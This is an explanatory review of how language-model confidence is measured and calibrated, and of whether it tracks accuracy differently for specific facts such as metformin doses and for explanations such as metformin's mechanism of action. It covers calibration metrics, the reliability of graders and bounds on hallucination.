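# Does a language model's confidence track its factual accuracy? Token probabilities and self-reported confidence for specific facts and for explanations

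## Two kinds of answer and what confidence in them means

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. People use these models to look up facts and explain things, and a false answer often reads as smoothly as a true one. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure of confidence, a number that indicates how likely an answer is to be true. They can get this number from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, from how often it gives the same answer when the question is repeated, or from what it writes when asked how sure it is. Calibration is how closely these numbers match the share of answers that are right.

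How well a language model's confidence tracks its accuracy may depend on what the user wants to know. For example, a user might ask for a specific fact, such as the usual starting dose of metformin, the most widely prescribed drug for type 2 diabetes, or for an explanation, such as how metformin lowers blood glucose. Neither question has a single undisputed answer, though both look like questions that any pharmacology textbook settles.

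### Checking the two answers

Cardinal Health's *Metformin Hydrochloride Tablets* (2025), a label on the website of the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends that adults start on 500 mg twice a day or 850 mg once a day, with meals. Both answers are right, though their daily totals differ. PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Metformin Hydrochloride*, which reproduces a US label revised in June 2026, has the same figures. For extended-release tablets, another acceptable answer is 500 mg once a day with the evening meal, according to a label copied in *FDA Label for Metformin Hydrochloride*. In Canada, sanofi-aventis Canada's *Product Monograph Including Patient Medication Information GLUCOPHAGE* (2026) lists a "usual dose" of three or four 500 mg tablets, or two or three 850 mg tablets, spread over the day, and advises starting lower without giving a number. A model that answers "500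 mg three times a day" when asked for the starting dose would be giving a usual dose instead.

Cardinal Health states without reservation that metformin reduces the amount of glucose the liver makes and the gut absorbs, and improves the body's response to insulin so that other tissues take up more glucose. Sanofi-aventis Canada says the drug's mode of action is "not fully understood".

The research literature is closer to the Canadian wording. *Low-dose metformin in the brain* (Ahmad and Akhtar, 2026), a review published in April, presents one account of how metformin acts in the liver as established. Metformin enters liver cells and inhibits complex I, the first enzyme in the chain that supplies most of a cell's energy. The cell runs short of energy, which switches on a sensor enzyme (AMPK) and suppresses the production of new glucose. In May, Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) wrote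 in *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control* that the idea that metformin works by inhibiting complex I in the liver had been refuted. They argue that blocking the enzyme takes millimolar concentrations of the drug, which patients on standard doses reach only in the intestine. To test whether metformin acts there, they bred mice whose intestinal lining makes a yeast enzyme that does the job of complex I but isn't blocked by metformin. The drug increased glucose uptake in the intestines of ordinary mice but not in those of the engineered mice.

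Other papers attribute metformin's effect to a wider range of mechanisms. Wu, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing metformin as a gut-targeted glucose-lowering therapy*, also emphasize the gut over the liver, but they list half a dozen effects there and call for studies to measure how much each contributes in humans. Khan and Khan (2026), in *Beyond the Liver*, review a pathway through the brain that is supported mainly by evidence from animals.

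Papers agree more on less detailed explanations of how metformin works. *Overview of Metformin and Neurodegeneration* reports a general consensus that the drug works mainly by reducing the liver's production of new glucose, but says that how it does so "remains contentious". *The Molecular Mechanisms of Metformin’s Action on Blood Lipid Profile* makes the same distinction. But Sebo and colleagues cite studies in which metformin did not lower the body's own glucose production in people with prediabetes or with recent or well-controlled diabetes. The more detail an explanation of metformin gives, the greater its risk of error.

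We can't check confidence against accuracy until we decide which answers are right. A grader whose key lists only "500 mg twice a day" will mark "850 mg once a day" as an error. A grader who relies on Ahmad and Akhtar will accept complex I in the liver as an answer, while one who relies on Sebo and colleagues will reject it. These choices change how well calibrated the model appears, even though its confidence stays the same.

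### How a model turns scores into an answer

A language model handles text as tokens. A token is a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a few digits; "metformin" may take several tokens, and "500" and "mg" are usually separate ones. At every step the model computes a score *z* for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using a formula called the softmax:

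*p*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the text so far is "The usual starting dose of metformin is", and only three tokens can come next, with these made-up scores: 4 for "500", 2 for "850" and 1 for "1000". The exponentials of the scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%.

The software then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "500". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one answer in nine will begin with "850". A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the formula. A temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "500" to 63%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 98%. Token probability normally means the value at a temperature of 1.

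The model adds the selected token to the text, then computes new scores for the next token based on the extended text. The next word is likely to be "twice" after "500 mg" but "once" after "850 mg". This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

Because each probability takes the earlier tokens into account, multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write this sequence probability as

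*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

where *x* is the question and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the answer. The product shrinks as answers grow. Five tokens at 90% each give 59%, while a hundred tokens at 90% each give about 0.003%, although the model was no less sure at any single step. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the *n*th root of the product, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In both of these examples it is 90%.

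These numbers measure the probability of a piece of text. The 84% in the example is the chance that "500" comes next, and it equals the chance that the dose is right only if the model's training happened to make the two match. They differ for "850", which has a probability of 11% but begins a good answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty that comes from the question, such as one with several valid answers, from uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Either can produce a low token probability.

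### Base models, assistants and reasoning models

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage changes what its probabilities mean. In the first stage, they train it on a large body of text to give a high probability to the token that actually came next, which produces a base model. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question about metformin with an answer or with more exam questions. Its probabilities estimate what usually comes next in similar text. If documents about metformin's starting dose mention 500 mg far more often than 850 mg, a good base model will favour "500" by a similar margin.

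Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on people's judgements of which answers are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). This stage rewards answers that people prefer. It does not require something given a probability of 84% to happen 84% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and that post-training makes their calibration worse, even where it improves accuracy. They think scoring is partly to blame. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for a high score train the model to guess.

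A reasoning model is further trained to write out its working, often at length, before it gives a final answer. This makes token probabilities harder to interpret, because the model computes the final answer's probabilities based partly on the working it has already written. Once the working has reached "500 mg", the "500" in the final answer may get a probability close to 100%, even if the reasoning that led to it was weak.

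### Where to read confidence, and who can

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of confidence. They can be used individually or combined into a probability for the whole sequence. They are available for every answer a model writes, with no extra computation, but they apply only to that particular wording of the answer.

A simple form of semantic confidence is the share of a model's repeated answers that have the same meaning, even if their wording differs. To measure it, someone asks the same question, say, ten times with sampling switched on and counts the answers that agree. For example, "500 mg twice daily" and "one 500 mg tablet morning and evening" count as the same answer.

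Self-reported confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". Collecting it requires no access to the model's internals, but it is also generated text and may be wrong in the same way as the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list hedges and refusals separately, as behavioural signals that users notice without asking for them.

Token probability and self-reported confidence can differ for the same answer, and token probability also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models answer questions from four datasets, then kept each answer fixed and measured its token probabilities after two different prompts. The geometric mean of those probabilities averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a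 confidence estimate. Right answers scored higher than wrong ones about 57% of the time after the bare question, which is close to chance, and about 76% of the time after the original prompt. The figure for self-reported confidence was 70%, better than one token-probability result and worse than the other, so a model's token probability means little unless the prompt is reported with it.

Someone using a commercial chatbot sees only text, so they can judge its confidence only from self-reports or by asking again. Developers who reach a model through a programming interface can sometimes request token probabilities too, usually as logarithms ("logprobs"). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a developer guide that covers GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, tells them to remove any request for logprobs unless they have set the model's "reasoning effort" to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that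 setting, so developers can get token probabilities from them by switching reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, do not. The same rule applies to temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the answers. A developer can put the metformin question to Astra twenty times and count the answers, but cannot set the temperature.

Access was also inconsistent in the previous generation. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the token the model had written, but that asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more candidate tokens produced a server error. In the metformin example, that error would prevent a user from seeing "850" ranked below "500". Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't have these limits, and Kim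 and Kang used them.

Users also can't easily look up how far to trust a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Two meanings of "precise"

"Precise" can mean accurate or detailed, and a comparison of doses with mechanisms has to keep the two meanings separate. Factual precision is the share of the claims in an answer that are true. To compute it, a grader splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each one. If eight out of ten claims are true, the factual precision is 80%. Specificity is how narrow a claim is. "500 mg twice a day" is more specific than "a few hundred milligrams", and "metformin inhibits complex I in liver cells" is more specific than "metformin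 acts on the liver".

An answer can be highly specific without being factually precise, and vice versa. "Start with 600 mg twice a day" is highly specific but does not match the label. "Metformin helps the body to control its blood sugar" has perfect factual precision but tells a patient very little. The dose question pushes a model towards a specific claim, since a reply without a number would hardly count as an answer. The mechanism question can be answered at any level of detail, and a vague answer will contain fewer errors. Explanations might therefore score better than doses even if the model knows no more about mechanisms than about doses.

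### The question

Suppose a model gives a dose with a confidence of 80%, and a claim about a mechanism with a confidence of 80% on the same measure. Are the two equally likely to be true? In symbols, the question is whether

P(true | confidence = *c*, dose) = P(true | confidence = *c*, mechanism)

holds for every level of confidence *c*. Good calibration overall does not guarantee it. If 65% of the doses and 95% of the mechanism claims at that level were true, an equal mixture of the two would be right exactly 80% of the time. The model would look perfectly calibrated, while a nurse checking doses would be relying on a number that was 15 points too high.

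Confidence may track accuracy differently for specific facts and for explanations. A model may have to memorise a fact such as a dose, whereas it can infer parts of a mechanism from other things it has learned. The two kinds of answer also differ in length, specificity and how easy they are to grade. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers have yet to agree on how to define confidence or correctness for open-ended answers.

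A direct test would ask the same models both questions about a long list of drugs, keep specificity as equal as possible, measure token probabilities the same way for both, and grade every claim against sources that allow for more than one right answer. A literature search up to early December 2026 found no such study. Existing experiments mostly test either short factual answers or claims from longer texts, so any conclusion about doses and mechanisms has to be inferred from them.

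## How calibration is measured

A calibration test needs a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is true. Researchers compare the two over many answers, because one answer can't show whether a model is well calibrated. A model that gives a wrong dose with 80% confidence may still be well calibrated, since about 20 in 100 answers at that confidence should be wrong.

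### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers with confidence *p* are true. It discriminates if true answers tend to have higher scores than false ones.

Suppose a model answers ten questions about drug doses and gets six right. One confidence score gives every answer 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, but a nurse with time to look up four of the doses could not tell which four to check. Another score gives the six right answers 99% and the four wrong ones 90%. It is badly calibrated, since none of the answers at 90% are right, but a nurse who looked up every answer below 95% would find all the mistakes.

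### Four measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a popular measure of calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are true. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are true, and conf is their average confidence. If each level of confidence has its own bin, the ECE is 0 for the score that puts every dose at 60% and 0.37 for the score that uses 99% and 90%.

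The ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose 50 answers have a confidence of 62% and 39 of them (78%) are true, while another 50 have a confidence of 78% and 31 of them (62%) are true. Confidence is higher for the less accurate group. But a single bin from 60% to 80% holds all 100 answers, with an average confidence of 70%, and 70 are true, so the ECE is 0. Splitting the bin at 70% raises it to 0.16. Narrow bins can make the ECE too high, because each holds few answers. If ten answers each have an 80% chance of being true, the share that is true will differ from 80% by about ten points on average, just by chance.

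Bins of equal width also work badly when most scores lie above 90%, since nearly all the answers then land in one bin. The adaptive form, often called adaptive calibration error (ACE), ranks the answers by confidence and cuts the list into *R* bins that hold equal numbers:

ACE = (1/*R*) Σᵣ |acc(*r*) − conf(*r*)|

*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) plots the calibration of language models using 15 bins with equal numbers of answers. Where scores are sparse, one of these bins may stretch from 20% to 60%, and overconfidence and underconfidence inside it can cancel out. Binned measures also give a perfect result to a score that repeats the model's overall accuracy for every answer.

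The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and its expected value is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability. The score combines calibration and discrimination, so a poor result doesn't show which of the two is poor. In the dose example, the Brier score is 0.24 for the confidence measure that assigns 60% to everything and 0.32 for the one that identifies every mistake.

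AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ P(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻)

In the example, AUROC is 0.5 for the flat score and 1 for the other. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score is 20 points too high.

A high AUROC may also mean only that the score separates easy questions from hard ones. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. They scored every answer to a question with the same number, the chance that an answer to that question would be right. This score could not separate right from wrong answers to the same question, but its AUROC was 0.83 and its ECE was 0.01.

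Xia and colleagues also compared ten confidence scores on eleven language models, and found that a score could do well on calibration but poorly on discrimination, or the reverse. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, a score based on sequence probability discriminated well (AUROC 0.84) but was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.39). A score based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, was well calibrated (ECE 0.05) but discriminated less well (AUROC 0.61).

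Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anyone with a set of marked answers can fit a formula that raises or lowers the scores without changing their order. Platt scaling, one such formula, reduced the ECE of the sequence-probability score on PopQA to 0.28 and left its AUROC at 0.84. If every answer has a score of 60%, such a formula cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones, because it gives them all the same new score.

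### Errors that cancel between groups

A calibrated score can still be too high for some groups of answers and too low for others. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a test that assigns some patients a 60% risk of cancer. The test is calibrated if 60% of them have cancer, but they may include one subgroup in which everyone does and another in which only 20% do.

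To measure this kind of error, Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a formula that splits the Brier score into three parts. Let *S* be the confidence score and *Y* the outcome. Let *C* be the share of true claims among all those with the same score, and *Q* the true probability for a particular claim, given everything known about it. For true-or-false claims,

E[(*S* − *Y*)²] = E[(*S* − *C*)²] + E[(*C* − *Q*)²] + E[*Q*(1 − *Q*)]

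where E means the average over all claims. The first term on the right is the calibration loss, the cost of scores that are too high or too low overall. The second is the grouping loss, the cost of giving one score to claims with different chances of being true. The last is the irreducible loss, which remains even if every score equals *Q*.

Take the earlier example of claims that all carry a confidence of 0.8, although 65% of those about doses and 95% of those about mechanisms are true. With 100 claims of each kind, and these shares as the values of *Q*, the split is:

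| | Doses | Mechanisms | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share true | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Calibration loss, (0.8 − 0.8)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping loss, (0.8 − *Q*)² | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Irreducible loss, *Q*(1 − *Q*) | 0.2275 | 0.0475 | 0.1375 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The score is off by 0.15 for each kind of claim, and the grouping loss is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225. If researchers analysed the two kinds separately, the same 0.0225 would appear as calibration loss in each.

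The true grouping loss could be larger. If the model knew the doses of common drugs better than those of rare ones, splitting the dose claims further into common and rare drugs would move some of the 0.1375 into the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that any such grouping gives a lower bound on the true grouping loss. They also show that binning makes the calibration loss look smaller and the grouping loss look larger. Chen and colleagues have since measured grouping loss in language models.

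Pooling can also make discrimination look better than it is. Suppose the model gave every dose a confidence of 0.65 and every mechanism 0.95. The Brier score would fall to 0.1375 and the AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.73, but the nurse still couldn't use the scores to tell a true dose from a false one. A comparison of doses and mechanisms therefore has to report calibration and discrimination separately for each.

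### Marking a number

All these measures depend on the answers having been graded correctly. For numerical answers, the grader has to recognise equal values, so that 0.5 g matches a key that lists 500 mg. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) uses a program to mark medical physics calculations. The program converts each answer to the unit of the reference value and accepts it if it is within a set tolerance of that value, between 0.5% and 2% depending on the task. It rejects answers that give a range or a list of alternatives.

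A fixed rule for grading numerical answers suits some quantities better than others. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised a set of short factual questions whose original grader required numbers to match the key to the last significant figure. That grader marked the answer "8,333 volunteers" wrong because the key was 8,282. The new keys give each numerical question its own accepted range. Counts up to 50 must match exactly, most numbers from 51 to 10,000 may be off by about 1%, and larger ones by about 5%. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%.

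A percentage tolerance is the wrong way to grade many answers about doses. A tolerance of 5% around 500 mg would accept 510 mg, which is not a standard tablet, and reject 850 mg, which is a correct starting dose of metformin if taken once a day. An answer key for doses needs to list the acceptable regimens, each with its amount, frequency and formulation.

True-or-false marking also treats 600 mg and 5,000 mg as the same error when the correct dose is 500 mg, though a tenfold overdose is far more dangerous. The four best models that Nusrat tested had nine answers marked wrong in total, and three of these were tenfold decimal slips in a radiation dose. The base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the answer and the correct dose can show the size of an error. It is 0.08 for 600 mg and 1 for 5,000 mg.

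The effect of the band's width depends on how far off the wrong answers are. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models solve 670 problems in atmospheric science by writing code. Widening the band from 5% to 20% raised GPT-5.5's accuracy only from 49.6% to 53.0%, so most of its wrong answers were far off. Removing problems with defective answer keys had a larger effect, raising accuracy by 6 to 18 points, depending on the model. A wrong formula can produce a large error in calculations like these, but models that recall a dose from memory may produce more near misses. Medical answer keys have faults too. Nusrat cites an audit, overseen by physicians, that flagged 27.3% of the test questions in MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of clinical calculations, as probably mislabelled.

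The grader also needs a rule for responses that don't give a single answer. Haas and colleagues mark a response as not attempted if it is "I don't know" or lists two candidates without choosing one. In their tests, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, or 19.2% of the full set. A calibration test that drops unattempted questions would cover only about a third of the set here, probably the questions on which the model was most confident.

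### Marking an explanation

An explanation usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the common remedy, which is to split the answer into atomic claims and compute its factual precision, the share of claims that a trusted source supports. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model split the biographies into claims, human annotators revised them, and other annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 35 claims and had a factual precision of 58.3%. Two annotators who checked the same text agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

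The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions, and warn against using the method on nuanced or debatable facts. The account of how metformin acts in the liver is debatable in this way, since Ahmad and Akhtar accept it and Sebo and colleagues reject it. Biographies also consist largely of dates, places and jobs, so results on them are better evidence about series of specific facts than about explanations.

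*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to biomedicine, with 8,573 questions drawn from research papers. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims, and a model with access to web pages checks them. Before scoring, the program drops repeated sentences and non-committal ones such as "I don't know". To test the splitting, Seo and colleagues compared how many claims GPT-4o and a human annotator produced, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o splits answers correctly, because two lists of the same length can contain different claims.

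The number of claims in a text depends on the method used to split it. *Molecular Facts* (2024) reports averages from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography across methods. This affects calibration as well as accuracy, because a method that produces more trivial claims, such as "metformin is a drug", raises the share that are true.

Splitting a text into separate claims can also remove the causal links that make it an explanation. For example, a splitter may turn "Metformin lowers blood glucose by inhibiting complex I in the liver" into "metformin lowers blood glucose" and "metformin inhibits complex I", and a grader may accept both. But the original sentence also claims that metformin lowers glucose by inhibiting complex I in the liver, which Sebo and colleagues dispute. If the split drops that causal claim, the grader never checks it, and an explanation with a false mechanism can score 100%.

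Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, counted such losses in 451 claims that a widely used splitter had taken from answers to everyday questions. Annotators found that 12.68% of the claims were incomplete, and about half of these had lost a condition, such as "if demand for gold jewellery disappeared". Each answer also contained an average of 1.24 causal or temporal links that were missing from its roughly 25 claims. These links are few compared with the claims, but in an explanation they may be what the user asked for. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found a related failure in biographies, where models combined true facts about different people with the same name into a false account of one person. FActScore rated these biographies too highly.

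When each claim keeps more context, one wrong detail makes the whole claim count as wrong. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to avoid both problems by storing a core statement separately from its qualifiers, such as time, place and cause, and marking each part. "Metformin lowers blood glucose" would be the core, and "by inhibiting complex I in the liver" would be a qualifier that can be marked wrong even if the core is right. They compared TriQua with two other methods on 157 biographies, and its scores came closest to those of human annotators. Biographies contain few statements about causes, so this result doesn't settle how well TriQua handles them.

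Claims from one explanation also tend to be right or wrong together. If a model places metformin's main effect in the wrong organ, several of the claims that follow will be wrong for the same reason. A hundred claims from four explanations are therefore effectively a smaller sample than a hundred answers about separate doses.

### When the grader is wrong

Checking claims by hand is expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a grader by two rates: its sensitivity *q*₁, the share of true answers that it accepts, and its specificity *q*₀, the share of false answers that it rejects. If a share *p* of the answers are true, the share it accepts is

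*q*₁*p* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *p*)

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and the grader accepts 90% of true answers and rejects 80% of false ones. Of the answers with 80% confidence, the grader will accept 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. Of those with 20% confidence, it will accept 34%. The model will look overconfident at high confidence and underconfident at low confidence, only because of the grader's errors.

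Grading errors distort a comparison more if the graders err in different ways. Suppose a model states dose claims and mechanism claims with 80% confidence, and 80% of each are true. The dose grader has an incomplete answer key, so it rejects every false claim but accepts only 85% of the true ones, and 68% of dose claims pass. The mechanism grader is lenient and accepts 98% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so 86% pass. The model would appear overconfident about doses and underconfident about mechanisms, although its confidence matches its accuracy on both.

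Automatic graders can be too lenient. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT grade biographies it had written, in which human annotators found 58.3% of the claims supported. ChatGPT marked 90.1% as supported when it had no source to consult and 65.1% when it was given passages from Wikipedia. Another automatic grader marked 58.7% as supported, almost exactly the human figure, but it was worse than ChatGPT at judging individual claims. Its total was close because it wrongly accepted about as many claims as it wrongly rejected. That is good enough for estimating an average, but calibration depends on matching each claim's verdict to its confidence score.

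If researchers know a grader's two rates, they can solve the formula for *p* to recover the true share. They can estimate the rates from a sample that humans also marked, but one correction may not fit every case. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction to two models can reverse the comparison between them if the grader treats their answers differently. The same formula implies that doses and mechanisms each need their own correction. Human markers also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how these carry over into the estimated rates. Researchers can correct for them if the human's mistakes and the grader's are independent, which is doubtful when both learned metformin's mechanism from the same textbooks.

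### Changing the wording and the answer

Even with perfect verdicts, the usual measures don't test whether a score responds to the right things. Xia and colleagues propose three additions:

- Robustness is whether the score stays the same when the instruction changes wording but the answer keeps its meaning.
- Stability is whether differently worded answers with the same meaning have the same score.
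- Sensitivity is whether answers with different meanings have different scores.

The first two measures equal 1 minus the average standard deviation of the score. To measure sensitivity, Xia and colleagues draw ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. They then compare the average difference in score between the largest and smallest groups with the average difference within the largest group.

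The study tested ten types of confidence score on four sets of factual questions. On PopQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, robustness and stability ranged from 0.89 to 1, while sensitivity never exceeded 0.25. Sequence probability had a sensitivity of 0.17 on PopQA and 0.20 on SciQ, compared with 0.03 and 0.07 for self-reported confidence. A score that the model computes before it writes an answer had a sensitivity of zero, because it cannot change with the answer, but it still ranked best when all the measures were combined.

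Robustness may have been high partly because the changes of wording were mild, such as "provide an answer to the question" in place of "answer the question". Kim and Kang's two prompts differed more, and the same answers got very different token probabilities under each. Sensitivity is also limited as a measure because it doesn't depend on which answers are true. A score can count as sensitive even if it rises for wrong answers, and as insensitive if it rightly gives "500 mg twice a day" and "850 mg once a day" the same high confidence. Sensitivity can therefore supplement AUROC but not replace it.

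Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask researchers to publish a calibration score with every benchmark result and to state which kind of confidence the score uses. They also want reviewers to treat a missing calibration score like missing training details.

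## Facts that must be memorised and facts that can be inferred

A language model can answer a question correctly because the answer was in its training text, or because it can work the answer out from a pattern. A model that has learned to add can solve 4,817 + 2,306 without having seen that sum before, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from a rule. If doses have to be memorised more often than mechanisms do, a model should make more mistakes about doses. That alone wouldn't show that its confidence is a worse guide to its accuracy on doses.

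### Arbitrary and systematic facts

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) call a fact arbitrary if nothing else in the training text shows whether it is true. Their example is a sentence about what a woman had for lunch last Tuesday. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala prove that a model trained to predict text well will make false statements about arbitrary facts, and that the minimum rate rises with the share of these facts that appear only once in its training text. They see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

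The proof assumes that no statement the model hasn't seen is much more likely to be true than the other unseen statements. This assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn their habits and guess correctly. Kalai and Vempala allow for such patterns with a factor *r*, which compares the most likely unseen statement with the average one. A larger *r* lowers the minimum error rate that the proof guarantees. They also derive a separate bound for each type of fact, so in principle doses and mechanisms could each have their own minimum error rate.

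### From writing answers to judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compare two tasks, writing a valid answer and recognising one, and show that a model that does badly at the second will also do badly at the first. The argument has four steps:

1. Divide all the plausible answers into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones.
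2. Make a pile of answers, half of them drawn from the training text and half drawn at random from *E*. Kalai and colleagues call the task of sorting this pile "Is-It-Valid".
3. Use the language model to do the sorting. Accept an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise.
4. Compare the share of the pile that this method sorts wrongly, *m*, with the share of errors among the answers the model writes, err.

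The result is

err ≥ 2*m* − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 arises because the errors together make up half of the pile, so each one makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of it. The sorter accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Every accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to *m*.

The sorter can also reject valid answers. Suppose the rejected valid answers make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the pile. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of the answers it writes will also fall below the threshold. Few of those can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid answers and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest are errors, and their rate is again about twice the rate of the sorter's mistakes.

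When a person's birthday is missing from the training text, one date is valid and 364 are errors, setting aside the answer "I don't know" for now. A model with no information about the birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date. It correctly rejects the errors, which make up half the pile, but wrongly rejects the valid date, which makes up the other half, so *m* is one half. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

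### Facts that appear only once

To estimate a model's error rate on a whole collection of facts, we need to know what share of them the training text left out. We can't count the missing facts directly, but we can estimate their share with a method that Alan Turing found. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, we can use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how often the model will be asked about a fact that the text left out.

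Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. For arbitrary facts, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the share of the model's responses that are false.
- sr is the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with an answer, divided by *N*. Examples that say "I don't know" don't count as answers.
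- min|*E*| is the number of plausible wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest. The 2 above it is the number of valid responses to each question, which are the right answer and "I don't know".
- *N* is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. This term allows for luck in which facts the training data happened to include.
- δ is the miscalibration at one threshold. It is the gap between the share of the model's own responses that have a probability above 1/min|*E*| and the share of training responses that do.

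This δ is a much weaker test than the expected calibration error, which compares confidence with outcomes across the whole range. A model that gives every possible response the same probability has a δ of 0, even though its probabilities don't distinguish correct responses from errors. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after ordinary training on text. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the responses above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to reduce δ.

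For birthdays, suppose that 20% of the training examples are singletons, that there are 364 wrong dates for each person and that *N* is 100 million. The second term is 2/364, or 0.005, and the third is (35 + 6 × 18.4) / 10,000, or 0.015. The minimum error rate is therefore 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. A well-calibrated base model would get at least about 18% of these responses wrong even if every birthday in its training text were correct.

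The bound is useful only with a lot of data. With a million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the minimum falls to about 0.08. With 10,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

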